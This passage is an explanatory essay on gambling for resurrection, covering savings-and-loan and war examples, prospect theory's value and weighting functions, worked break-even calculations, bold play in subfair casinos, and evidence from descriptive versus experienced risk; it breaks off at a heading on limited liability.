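# Gambling for resurrection: do agents who are behind take desperate risks?

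## What gambling for resurrection means, and why prospect theory predicts it

A gambler bets $50 on each of two coin tosses and loses both. She is $100 down, so she doubles her stake to $100 for the third toss. She breaks even if she wins, but if she loses she is $200 down, twice what she would have lost by stopping.

Economists and political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when an agent that is losing takes a bad bet because it might restore the agent's position. The agent can be a person at a casino, but the phrase is mostly used for failing banks and losing governments. The coin toss above is a fair bet, but the bets that made the phrase popular were usually worse than fair, and other people would bear much of the damage if they failed.

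### Banks, then wars

The term's use in banking owes a lot to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took government-insured deposits and lent the money out, mostly for housing. Many became insolvent, and the government covered the losses. The standard explanation was that the owner of a failing thrift could put insured deposits into risky loans, keep the profit if the loans were repaid and leave the government with the losses if they weren't. Akerlof and Romer (1993), reviewing economists' work on the crisis in *Looting*, list "gambling on resurrection", "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football" among the nicknames for this explanation.

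In *Europe's Zombie Megabanks and the Differential Regulatory Arrangements*, Kane compares the deals of "zombie" banks (insolvent but still open) to Hail-Mary passes, the long, hopeful throws that a losing American football team makes in the last seconds. Prudent loans earn too little to cover a large shortfall, so the managers turn to deals that lose money on average but have a small chance of a very large payoff. The larger the shortfall, the more tempting these deals become.

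Akerlof and Romer doubted that gambling for resurrection explained the thrift failures. An owner who hopes a risky loan will pay off still wants to know who the borrower is, but many thrifts had not asked borrowers to fill in applications. They argued that these owners were looting, by paying themselves more than the firm was worth and letting it default. Large losses in a failed institution's records are therefore not enough to show that it gambled on recovery.

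In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the phrase to war, where a leader may keep fighting for a lost cause because stopping would mean removal from office.

Neither the bankers' version nor the war version relies on how losing affects people psychologically. A banker with insured deposits, or a leader whose job depends on victory, might take the same gamble through calculation alone. Prospect theory gives a different reason.

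### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the gambler's third toss, that is half of $0 plus half of −$200, or −$100, the same as if she stops. Suppose she instead plays a casino game with the same stakes that she wins 45% of the time. Her expected position is then −$110, so the bet costs her $10 on average. A risk-neutral agent, who looks only at expected value, would be indifferent between tossing the coin and stopping, but would refuse the casino game.

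Most people are not risk neutral. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, such as $500 over an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, while a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. One measure of this attitude is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

In expected utility theory, the traditional economic model, each level of total wealth has a utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility. Economists normally assume that the utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Losing $100 then takes away more utility than winning $100 adds, so the agent is risk-averse and dislikes even fair bets. Barberis (2009) points out in *A Model of Casino Gambling* that such an agent always turns down a bet on its wealth with negative expected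 value. It therefore rejects the casino's 45% game no matter how much it has already lost.

### The value function

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) criticised expected utility as a description of how people choose and proposed a replacement. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised the replacement into cumulative prospect theory, the form most later work uses, and estimated its parameters.

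The biggest change is that people value gains and losses instead of total wealth. Gains and losses need a zero to count from, and this zero is the reference point. It is often what the person owned at the start, though nothing in the mathematics forces that choice. An agent whose current position lies below its reference point is in the loss domain. The value function turns a gain or loss of x dollars into subjective value, and with the 1992 estimates it reads:

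v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent of 0.88 bends the curve, so the second hundred dollars lost hurts less than the first. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5 and a loss of $200 a value of −238.3, a difference of 108.8. The curve is concave above the reference point, as in the traditional model, but convex below it. This convexity makes a desperate bet attractive, because for someone who is already $100 down, winning $100 back removes more pain than losing another $100 adds.

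The factor of 2.25, usually written lambda, measures loss aversion, the extra weight people give a loss compared with an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman also tested this directly by offering people an even chance of losing a fixed sum and asking how large the possible win had to be for them to accept the bet. The median answer was $202 for a possible loss of $100, and $61 for a possible loss of $25.

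### The weighting function

The second change concerns probabilities. In prospect theory people do not multiply each value by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which for simple gambles comes from this function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Putting some probabilities through the formula gives:

| True probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
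|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 5.5% | 18.6% | 42.1% | 71.2% | 91.2% |
| Weight for a loss | 4.0% | 17.0% | 45.4% | 77.5% | 94.5% |

People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to middling and large ones. Barberis stresses that these weights describe how much a chance matters to a person's choice, not what she believes the odds are. Someone who buys a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning knows the odds, but gives that chance more weight than one in a thousand when she decides.

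With more than two outcomes, the calculation has one more step, which gave the cumulative version its name. The weight of a loss is w applied to the probability of doing at least that badly, minus w applied to the probability of doing worse. In a die game that Tversky and Kahneman use as an illustration, the player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The possible losses are $5, $3 and $1, each with a probability of one sixth. The $5 loss gets a weight of w(1/6), about 0.23, the $3 loss gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), about 0.12, and the $1 loss gets about 0.10. The worst outcome gets the most weight, although all three losses are equally likely.

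### The third toss, worked through

Suppose the gambler who is $100 down takes the money she arrived with as her reference point. If she stops, she has a sure loss of $100, which has a value of −129.5. If she tosses again, she has a 50% chance of being $200 down and a 50% chance of breaking even, which has a value of 0.454 × −238.3, or −108.2. Tossing has the less negative value, so she tosses again.

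She also takes the casino's version of the bet. The 55% chance of the further loss gets a weight of 0.486, so the bet's value is −115.7. This is still higher than the value of stopping, even though the bet loses her $10 on average. She is gambling for resurrection in the strict sense, without insurance against her losses or the threat of being fired.

The result comes from the curvature of the value function over losses and the underweighting of a 50% chance. Loss aversion doesn't affect it. Every outcome in the comparison is a loss or zero, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both sides and cancels out.

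Loss aversion affects her choice again as soon as the reference point moves. Suppose she has written off the $100 and now counts her present position as zero. The same toss is then an even chance of winning or losing $100, worth 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −35. Walking away is worth zero, so she walks away. She has no more or less money than before, but she now refuses the bet at fair odds, when earlier she would have taken it even at poor odds.

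Tversky and Kahneman's participants repeatedly chose on a computer between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, which let the experimenters estimate each person's certainty equivalent. For the median participant, an even chance of losing $200 was as bad as a sure loss of $89, so a typical participant who faced a sure loss of $100 would have preferred that gamble. An even chance of losing $100 matched a sure loss of $42, close to the $41 the formula gives. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, people made the risk-seeking choice 87% of the time, compared with 10% for gains of the same likelihood, and all 25 participants showed this pattern.

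The experiment had only 25 subjects, though, all graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. They received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so no one lost money. More importantly here, the losses were only possible outcomes shown on a screen. The experiment showed that people take risks to avoid a loss they are about to suffer, which is not quite the same as taking risks after a loss. To extend the result to people who have already lost, we have to assume that their reference point stays fixed as losses accumulate.

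Barberis makes that assumption and models a gambler who makes fair coin-toss bets over an evening. Over a wide range of parameters, the gambler enters the casino planning to keep playing while he is winning and to leave once he starts losing. The plan appeals to him because it limits his losses and preserves a small chance of a long winning run, and he gives small chances too much weight. Five wins in a row have a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the formula for gains gives them a weight of roughly 10%. After four wins, though, the fifth has a 50% chance and a weight of only 42%, so continuing is no longer attractive. Once he is playing, he therefore wants to stop after a significant gain and, contrary to his plan, to continue when he is behind. In this model, a person who knows the odds and sincerely intends to cut his losses can still end up chasing them.

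### Whether losers gamble, and why

Evidence that losers take more risks doesn't show that they do so because losses feel different. Ransom, in *Gambling on War*, draws on prospect theory to explain why European leaders in the First World War pursued risky military strategies and did not end the war sooner. But Downs and Rocke's mechanism, fear of removal, could produce the same reckless offensives even if losses did not feel different to leaders, so we can't tell from the offensives alone which explanation is right.

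Cases where one cause changes and the other stays fixed can help tell them apart. If a bank's owners keep gambling even when they must cover every loss themselves, insurance was not the whole reason. If a gambler stops chasing a loss once she has come to terms with it, though her wealth and the odds are unchanged, that is hard to explain without a reference point.

The question of cause also arises for computer programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation, usually to maximise the expected total reward. This total has no reference point separating gains from losses, so a program that maximised its expected value perfectly would be risk neutral in reward, and a bad start alone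 would give it no reason to accept a bet with lower expected reward later. If a trained program does gamble when it is behind, the cause must be a different objective, imperfect training, or a task that gives reward only for finishing above some threshold.

A losing agent can take two kinds of desperate risk. A long shot, like the Hail-Mary pass, has a small chance of full recovery and a large chance of a further loss. A rare-ruin bet will probably bring recovery but carries a small chance of catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman's participants treated the two differently. They considered a 99% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $380, so someone facing a sure loss of $390 would have taken the bet for its 1% chance of losing nothing. They considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, although the average loss is only $4, so someone facing a sure loss of $10 would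 have accepted it rather than take the bet.

Prospect theory therefore predicts both desperate long shots and, at least at these stakes, some caution about rare ruin. The prediction of caution is less certain when ruin is very unlikely. The weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it completely. A trader who treats a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin as zero will take the rare-ruin bet, and a formula that always overweights small probabilities cannot describe his behavior.

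## Formal analysis: how much a losing agent will overpay for a chance to recover

The convexity of her value function alone does not explain why the gambler who was $100 down took a bet with only a 45% chance of winning. If she counted a 55% chance of losing as exactly 55%, the bet would be worth −131.1 to her and stopping would be worth −129.5, so she would narrowly refuse. Convexity can make an unfair bet attractive, but there is a limit to how unfair the bet can be, which a short calculation gives.

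### The break-even inequality

Suppose an agent is down L dollars. It can accept the loss, or it can take a bet that brings it back to zero with probability p and otherwise costs it a further K dollars. Accepting has a value of −2.25 × L^0.88. Winning the bet has a value of zero, so the bet as a whole has a value of −(1 − p) × 2.25 × (L + K)^0.88. The agent gambles if the bet has the less negative value, which simplifies to:

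1 − p < (L / (L + K))^0.88

A risk-neutral agent follows the same rule without the exponent. L / (L + K) is less than one, so raising it to the power 0.88 makes it slightly larger, and the prospect-theory agent therefore tolerates a slightly higher chance of failure.

An agent that is $100 down and can stake another $100 on an even-money bet will accept a chance of losing of up to 54.3%, because half to the power 0.88 is 0.543. It therefore takes the bet whenever the chance of winning is above 45.7%, where 50% would be fair. At that limit the bet loses $8.70 on average. The agent would accept a bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins on 18 of the 38 pockets (47.4%).

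Suppose the same agent has a 5% chance of winning back the $100. A fair stake would be $5.26, but the agent will risk up to $6.00, which is 14% more. The excess stays close to 14% for even smaller chances. A lottery that paid out only half its takings would charge about twice the fair price, so this agent would never buy a ticket to recover its loss, although it could do so if it overweighted small chances.

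These numbers depend on an exponent that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 students. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. Its average for losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, which makes the curve more convex. The table shows the most that an agent $100 down would stake on a bet that could bring it back to zero.

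| Chance of recovery | Fair stake | Highest stake, exponent 0.88 | Highest stake, exponent 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.26 | $6.00 | $7.49 |
| 25% | $33 | $39 | $50 |
| 50% | $100 | $120 | $165 |
| 75% | $300 | $383 | $605 |
| 95% | $1,900 | $2,909 | $6,699 |

With the lower exponent, the agent accepts an even-stakes bet whenever its chance of winning is above 38.9%. It still overpays only modestly for long shots, paying $7.49 for one worth $5.26. It overpays much more for the bets at the bottom of the table, where it will probably recover but risks a very large further loss.

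Estimates of the exponent vary too much to put much trust in any one of them. *The shape of the utility function under risk in the loss domain* (Etchart-Vincent, 2009) lists median estimates from different experiments that range from 0.73 to 0.96, which would put the limit for an even-stakes bet between 39.7% and 48.6%. Imai and colleagues found that the best predictor of a study's estimates was the method used to elicit choices. For example, people who filled in a list of choices showed less curvature than people who chose between two options at a time.

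### Why the favourite bet lands on break-even

Loss aversion cancels out of the inequality, as it did for the third coin toss, so its strength makes no difference. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates, Brown, Imai and colleagues found an average of 1.955. Using that figure instead of 2.25 would leave every number in the table unchanged.

Loss aversion starts to matter when a bet could carry the agent past zero. Suppose the agent that is $100 down can choose among three fair bets, each of which costs a further $100 if it fails. A two-in-three chance of winning $50 has a value of −126.3, a little better than stopping at −129.5. An even chance of winning $100, which would bring the agent back to zero, has a value of −119.1. A one-in-three chance of winning $200 has a value of −139.7, which is worse than stopping, because the second $100 of winnings would be a gain and gains count for less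 than half as much as losses. If the agent were not loss averse, the $200 bet would narrowly be the best of the three.

So an agent of this kind looks for a bet that just fills the hole. (Strictly, its ideal target is about eight cents above zero, because the power function is extremely steep right next to the reference point. This is a quirk of the formula and nobody should expect to see it in a casino.)

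### Deeper holes and bigger bets

Only the ratio of K to L matters in the inequality, so an agent that is $100 down and considering a $100 bet faces the same calculation as one that is $1 million down and considering a $1 million bet. This scale invariance comes from the choice of a power function. Tversky and Kahneman note that, in their theory, multiplying all outcomes of a gamble by a constant multiplies its certainty equivalent by the same constant if and only if the value function is a power function. Their data on losses fitted this pattern well, but the losses went no higher than $400.

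Scale invariance implies that a bet of a fixed size becomes less attractive as the gambler's losses grow beyond the stake. When she is $100 down, she will stake $100 at even money if her chance of winning is at least 45.7%. When she is $1,000 down, the same bet can only move her to −$900 or −$1,100. The value function is almost straight over that short range, so she is almost risk neutral and wants a chance of at least 49.7%. She therefore refuses to put $100 on red but would put $1,000 on it, since the larger bet could bring her back to zero.

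If she keeps taking the bet that would restore her, her stakes double with each loss. Starting at $100 down, she has about a 4% chance of losing five times in a row on red, which would put her $3,200 down. She would then find a $3,200 bet exactly as attractive as the first $100 bet. Nothing in the value function would make her stop before she runs out of money or the casino refuses her bets. This assumes that she considers each bet separately. A gambler who thought of ten small bets as one plan for winning back $1,000 might accept the small bets too.

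People's attitudes to risk probably do not stay the same as the stakes grow. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, found that people became more risk averse over gains as the amounts rose, which a power function cannot reproduce. A logarithmic value function fitted their data better. If losses also follow a logarithmic curve, bets to recover everything become more tempting as the loss grows. For illustration, let the pain of a loss be proportional to log(1 + loss/100), with the loss in dollars. An agent that is $100 down then accepts a bet that will either erase its loss or double it if the chance of winning is above 36.9%. An agent that is $1,000 down accepts such a bet at any chance above 21.2%. Bouchouicha and Vieider paid people for their choices about gains but asked about losses only hypothetically, so their evidence is weaker for losses,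 which are what matter here.

### An agent that cares only about the target

Lowering the exponent in the power function makes the agent more desperate. At 0.1, it would accept an even-stakes bet with a 7% chance of winning. As the exponent approaches zero, all losses become equally bad, and only getting back to the reference point has any value. Such an agent would accept any bet that might get it there if the alternative was certain failure.

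Dubins and Savage studied an agent like this in a 1965 book on gambling. Shepp (2009) retells their story of a debtor whom the mafia will kill if he does not repay his debt in full. He has some money, but less than he owes, and is in a casino where every bet is unfavourable. Being one dollar short is as fatal as having nothing, so he wants to maximise his chance of reaching the full amount.

Dubins and Savage proved that he can do no better than bold play. On even-money bets, this means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after their book, gives formulas for comparing bold play with timid play, in which the gambler makes the same small bet over and over. Suppose the debtor has $50, owes $100 and can bet on red at American roulette:

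| Strategy | Chance of reaching $100 |
|---|---|
| One bet of $50 | 47.4% |
| Repeated bets of $10 | 37.1% |
| Repeated bets of $1 | 0.5% |

The casino keeps an average of about 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. A debtor who bets $1 at a time makes about 940 bets before he finishes and loses an average of $49.49 of his $50. Since he must end with either $100 or nothing, the average of 51 cents left over means he has about a 0.5% chance of ending with $100. The bold debtor stakes his $50 only once, so he loses an average of $2.63.

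The relative difference grows as he falls further behind. With $25, bold play requires two wins in a row, first with $25 and then with $50, and succeeds 22.4% of the time. Betting $1 at a time succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts.

This makes it easy to see that bold play beats small bets, but proving that it beats every other strategy, including those that mix large and small stakes, is harder. Siegrist proves this by checking whether the gambler could do better by making one different bet and playing boldly from then on. If a single departure never helps, a series of them can't help either.

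But other strategies can do as well as bold play. If the debtor has $60 and a target of $100, bold play means staking $40. He does equally well by first staking $10 and trying to reach $100 without falling below $50, provided that he bets everything if he does fall to $50. An observer who saw only the $10 bet might think he was being cautious.

His recklessness also depends on the odds. On a wheel where he won on 20 of the 38 pockets, $1 bets would take him from $50 to $100 with a probability of 99.5%, while a single $50 bet would succeed only 52.6% of the time. Siegrist shows that timid play is optimal when the odds are favourable and the smallest bet is $1. An agent that cares only about reaching a target will therefore choose a slow, safe option if one exists and there is enough time, and will gamble everything when every option loses money on average.

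Bold play is also not always optimal when the casino caps each bet, as Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Schweinsberg (2004) explains why in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the target is $100, the cap is $30 and the gambler has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19 and needs four wins in a row to reach the target. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20 and needs only three. When each bet is very unlikely to win, this difference makes $29 the better stake.

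### When value falls steeply near ruin

The power function keeps flattening as losses grow, which can't be right for losses of every size. At some point, losing one more dollar means a person loses her house, and Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1979 that the value function might become concave again for large losses because they force people to change how they live.

Even one steep drop in the value curve can greatly change the chance of recovery an agent requires. Suppose that being $200 down means ruin, and that ruin is as painful as a $1,000 loss on the original curve. An agent that is $100 down and risks another $100 now needs a chance of recovery above 86.8%, up from 45.7%. If it risks only $99, a loss would leave it a dollar short of ruin, and it still accepts any chance above 45.4%. The agent keeps gambling when it is behind, but limits its stakes to just what it can lose without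 being ruined.

Etchart-Vincent looked for such a drop in the value functions of 30 French students who also earned wages. She asked each student for a series of hypothetical losses, each of which felt worse than the one before by the same amount. She kept the probabilities constant so that probability weighting could not distort the answers. One student's series was €150, €1,400, €4,600, €9,890, €13,820, €16,770 and €19,400. The gaps widen at first, as they should if each extra euro hurts less than the one before, but after €9,890 they narrow, which means each extra euro hurts more.

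Seven of the 30 students showed this pattern, while 18 had curves that were convex throughout. The turning points ranged from about €2,500 to €16,600 and had little to do with the size of the losses. One student's curve was still strongly convex at €59,240. Etchart-Vincent notes that the losses were not ruinous. She had tried larger ones in a pilot, up to the price of a flat, but the students, who were about 21, did not seem to grasp what losing that much would mean. Her results fit older findings that business managers take fewer risks when a loss could ruin them. However, her results can't show how large a loss would ruin any particular person.

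The drop makes an agent cautious only before she reaches it. Suppose instead that being $100 down already means ruin unless she recovers tonight, and that a larger debt would make things no worse. Stopping is then as bad as losing the bet, so she accepts any chance of winning, however small. The debtor in the casino is in this position. The same person might refuse a bet with an 80% chance of winning when a loss would ruin her, but accept one with a 1% chance when she is already ruined unless she wins.

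## Formal analysis: which catastrophes a prospect-theory agent seeks and which it avoids

The agent in the break-even calculations gave every probability its true weight, and it overpaid most for bets that would probably return it to even but might end in a huge loss. With prospect theory's weighting function added, the agent now overpays most for long shots instead, and it pays less than the fair price for bets that carry a small chance of ruin.

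### The fourfold pattern

The value curve and the weights together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table shows the sure gain or loss that their median participant found equivalent to a chance of winning or losing $100.

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Losing $100 | $8 | $84 |

A 5% chance of winning $100 is worth $5 on average, and a 95% chance is worth $95. People sought risk when a win was unlikely, valuing the 5% chance at $14, and avoided it when a win was likely. Losses reversed the pattern. People would have paid up to $8 to remove a 5% risk of losing $100, but they preferred a 95% risk of losing $100 to a sure loss of $90, even though the gamble loses $95 on average. Of the 25 participants, 22 showed all four tendencies. This explains how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

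An agent that is already behind, and whose bets can at best bring it back to break-even, faces only the losses in the bottom row. It therefore seeks the risk of a long shot, which will very likely end in a loss, and avoids the risk of a rare-ruin bet, which is very unlikely to.

### Adding the weights

To include the weights in the break-even inequality, we replace the chance of failure, 1 − p, with its decision weight:

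w(1 − p) < (L / (L + K))^0.88

As before, L is the present loss and K the further loss if the bet fails. Rearranging gives the largest total loss the agent will risk:

L + K = L / w(1 − p)^(1/0.88)

An agent that is $100 down is offered a bet with a 5% chance of full recovery. The bet fails 95% of the time, and the formula gives this a weight of 0.850. Raising 0.850 to the power 1/0.88 gives 0.831, and $100 divided by 0.831 is $120.30. The agent will therefore stake up to $20.30, almost four times the fair stake of $5.26, and would buy a ticket from a lottery that pays out only half its takings. If it used the actual probabilities instead of the weights, it would stake only up to $6.00.

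If the gamble has a 99% chance of recovery and a 1% chance of ruin, the agent gives ruin a weight of 0.0397. By the same steps, it would accept a total loss of up to about $3,900. A risk-neutral agent would accept up to $10,000, since 1% of $10,000 is the $100 it has already lost. An agent with the same value curve but accurate weights would accept up to about $18,700.

The next table extends the earlier one, again for an agent that is $100 down. The stakes are losses on top of that $100.

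| Chance of recovery | Fair stake | Highest stake, value curve only | Highest stake, curve and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.26 | $6.00 | $20.30 |
| 25% | $33 | $39 | $70 |
| 50% | $100 | $120 | $145 |
| 75% | $300 | $383 | $303 |
| 95% | $1,900 | $2,909 | $1,110 |
| 99% | $9,900 | $18,638 | $3,814 |

The two effects almost cancel when the chance of recovery is about 75%. The agent accepts worse than fair odds when the chance is lower than that, and requires better than fair odds when it is higher.

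We can check both ends of the table against what people chose. The median participant found a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $84. If we scale both losses up in proportion, a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 95% chance of losing $119. This implies a stake of $19, close to the formula's $20.30.

The evidence is thinner at the other end, because only two gambles had a 1% chance of a loss. People found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. The first answer implies that someone $100 down would risk a total loss of about $6,700, and the second implies about $2,900. Both are below $10,000, so the caution is real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two. Both figures also depend on answers about a few hundred dollars scaling up to thousands.

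### Reaching ruin by doubling

An agent that refuses a bet with a small chance of ruin can still end up taking one as a series of separate bets. For example, an agent that is $100 down could bet $100 on a fair coin, double its stake after each loss, and stop when it gets back to zero or has lost six times. The probability of six losses in a row is 1 in 64, so this plan has a 98.4% chance of full recovery and a 1.6% chance of leaving the agent $6,400 down.

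The agent refuses this if it is offered as a single gamble. The formula gives the 1-in-64 chance a weight of 0.053, more than three times the actual probability, and a loss of $6,400 is 38.9 times as painful as a loss of $100. The gamble is therefore 0.053 × 38.9, or about 2.07, times as bad as stopping and accepting the $100 loss, with a value of −267 compared with −129.5.

But each toss looks better than stopping, just as the third toss did to the gambler who had lost $100. The agent rates tossing as 0.84 times as bad as stopping, however many times the loss has doubled. If it keeps its original reference point and considers one toss at a time, it takes all six, which together make up the gamble it refused. Some rogue traders have run up enormous losses by doubling in much the same way.

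The agent changes its mind as in Barberis's casino model, but here the change concerns losses. It gives the $6,400 loss too much weight while that loss is a rare event, and too little once it is one toss away. Barberis also considered a gambler who foresees this change. He knows he will keep playing when he is behind, which creates a small chance of a very large loss, so he almost always stays out of the casino unless he can bind himself in advance, for example by leaving his bank card at home.

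To see how foresight changes what the doubling agent does, we can work backward from the last toss. With one toss left, it would play. With two left, it would also play, but only barely, because a 25% chance of quadrupling its loss is 0.994 times as bad as stopping. With three left, it would stop, because a one-in-eight chance of multiplying its loss by eight is 1.21 times as bad as stopping. At the start, with six tosses available, it knows that if it started, it would play at most three times and stop if it was $800 down. Starting therefore carries the same one-in-eight chance of multiplying its loss by eight, so it refuses the first toss. If it had only $100 and no way to get more, it would take one toss and leave.

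### Risks learned from experience

In all the experiments behind these weights, people read the probabilities on a page or a screen. Gamblers and traders often have to learn them by watching what happens. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option. Each press showed a random outcome from that option, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

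Two of the choices resemble the bets that a losing agent faces:

| Sure loss | Gamble | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% chance of losing 32 points | 36% | 72% |
| 3 points | 80% chance of losing 4 points | 72% | 44% |

As the fourfold pattern predicts, the students who read the odds mostly avoided the unlikely large loss and mostly gambled when a loss was likely anyway. The students who sampled did the reverse. The stakes were just two cents a point, and only 25 students answered each question in each form, but later work has found an effect in the same direction.

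One cause is sampling error. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total, which is too few to learn much about a rare event. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its true frequency gambled, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. People who draw small samples are more likely to see a rare event too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see the loss once or never, while about 323 will see it more than twice.

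With a 1% risk the distortion is much greater. Someone who tries the bet 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the loss, and she would need 69 tries to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. If she never sees it and trusts her experience, she believes the bet is safe and will accept it however large the hidden loss is. Someone who sees the loss once in 20 tries estimates the risk at 5%. With the formula's weight for 5%, she would risk a total loss of at most about $1,200 to recover $100, so she is more cautious than someone who had read the true odds. A group of such people estimates the risk correctly on average, but about four in five of them would take the bet however large the loss.

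*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When one option was safe and the other risky, as in the losing agent's situation, choices based on reading descriptions differed from choices based on sampling outcomes by about 20 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when both options were risky. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

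Sampling error explains only part of the gap. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where people happened to see the outcomes at close to their true frequencies. In five of the six problems with enough data, those people still chose differently from people who had read the odds, mostly as if they gave rare events less weight. People may have given more weight to recent outcomes. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted her choice better than the first half did. But across the larger set of studies, this pattern appeared only when people could decide when to stop sampling, so it may be due more to when they chose to stop than to forgetting earlier draws.

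### What weight does a 1% risk get?

Researchers disagree about how people weigh a rare event once they have seen it. The answer matters a great deal to an agent that is $100 down and has a 99% chance of recovery:

| Weight given to a 1% chance of ruin | Largest total loss accepted |
|---|---|
| 4.0% (the 1992 formula) | $3,900 |
| 1.7% | $10,000 |
| 1.0% | $18,700 |
| 0.5% | $41,200 |
| 0% | No limit |

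The value curve pushes the agent towards the bet, so an accurate view of the risk is not enough to make the agent cautious. To be as careful as a risk-neutral agent, it has to give the 1% chance a weight of at least 1.7%.

Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, fitted prospect theory to choices from two older data sets and three new experiments. After they allowed for sampling bias, people who learned the odds from experience overweighted small probabilities more than people who read a description of them. They explain this by suggesting that people estimate frequencies imprecisely, which pulls their estimates towards the middle of the scale and so raises the small ones. On this account, an agent that has seen the catastrophe happen should be even more wary of the rare-ruin bet than the formula predicts.

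*Are Black Swans Really Ignored* (2016) reports instead that experience reduced the overweighting of small probabilities but did not reverse it. That would put the agent's weight for a 1% chance between 1% and 4%, which could be above or below the 1.7% threshold.

Wulff and colleagues counted 14 published analyses that found overweighting in choices from experience and 12 that found underweighting. They suspect the type of choice explains some of the disagreement. In their own data, weights close to the true probabilities fitted best when people chose between a safe option and a risky one. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about this estimate, but if it is right, the losing agent accepts the rare-ruin bet up to $18,700, and its highest stake on the 5% long shot falls from $20.30 back to $6.00. It also accepts the six doublings as a single gamble, whose value rises from −267 to −79.

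These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap…*, point out that people can see a rare event less often than its true odds predict and still give too much weight to the few times they see it. People ignore a catastrophe they have never seen, but may overreact to one they have seen once. Measuring weights against the true odds combines both effects, while measuring them against what each person saw isolates the overweighting.

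In two experiments, Tiede and colleagues also had people choose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled. This mixture fits many losers better than reading or sampling alone, because a gambler knows exactly how much she has lost but may know the bet only from playing it. People seemed to weigh probabilities the same way for both options, even though the weights differed clearly between people who only read about their options and people who only sampled them. How a loser weighs a catastrophe may therefore depend partly on how she learned about her alternative.

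In these experiments, participants lost nothing by sampling a bad outcome and could carry on, whereas ruin ends the game. A gambler who uses the doubling plan on 20 separate evenings has a 73% chance of recovering every time. If six losses in a row would ruin her, every such gambler who is still playing has always recovered, whatever the true risk.

### Very small probabilities

The weighting formula is much less reliable for probabilities below 1%. It gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin a weight of 0.17%, about 17 times the true probability. With that weight, an agent that is $100 down would risk a total loss of up to $137,000, although a fair gamble would allow a loss of $1 million. If the weight equaled the true probability, the limit would be $3.5 million.

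Another formula fits the middle of the probability range about equally well. Prelec proposed it in 1998, and several of the studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed use it. In its simplest form, the weight is exp(−(−ln p)^a). With a = 0.65, it stays within two percentage points of the 1992 formula for losses at every probability between 5% and 95%, so the two would be hard to distinguish in an experiment on moderate probabilities. At 1 in 10,000, though, it gives a weight of 1.4%, and the largest loss the agent will risk drops to about $12,000, one-eleventh of the limit under the 1992 formula.

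Neither formula allows for people ignoring the risk altogether. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to neglect some very small probabilities, but their theory does not specify where neglect begins. Imagine an agent that follows the 1992 formula but treats anything below 1 in 10,000 as impossible. It refuses six doublings as a single gamble because it overweights the 1.6% chance of losing $6,400, but it accepts fourteen because it ignores the 1-in-16,384 chance of ending up $1.6 million down.

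## Why an agent with no special attitude to losses may also gamble

An agent that only adds up money, with no value curve or decision weights, can still take a bad bet when it is behind. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it closes today, its owner gets nothing. If it gambles and loses another $50 million, she still gets nothing and the lenders bear the extra loss. If it gambles and wins $50 million, she gets $40 million.

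### Limited liability as an option

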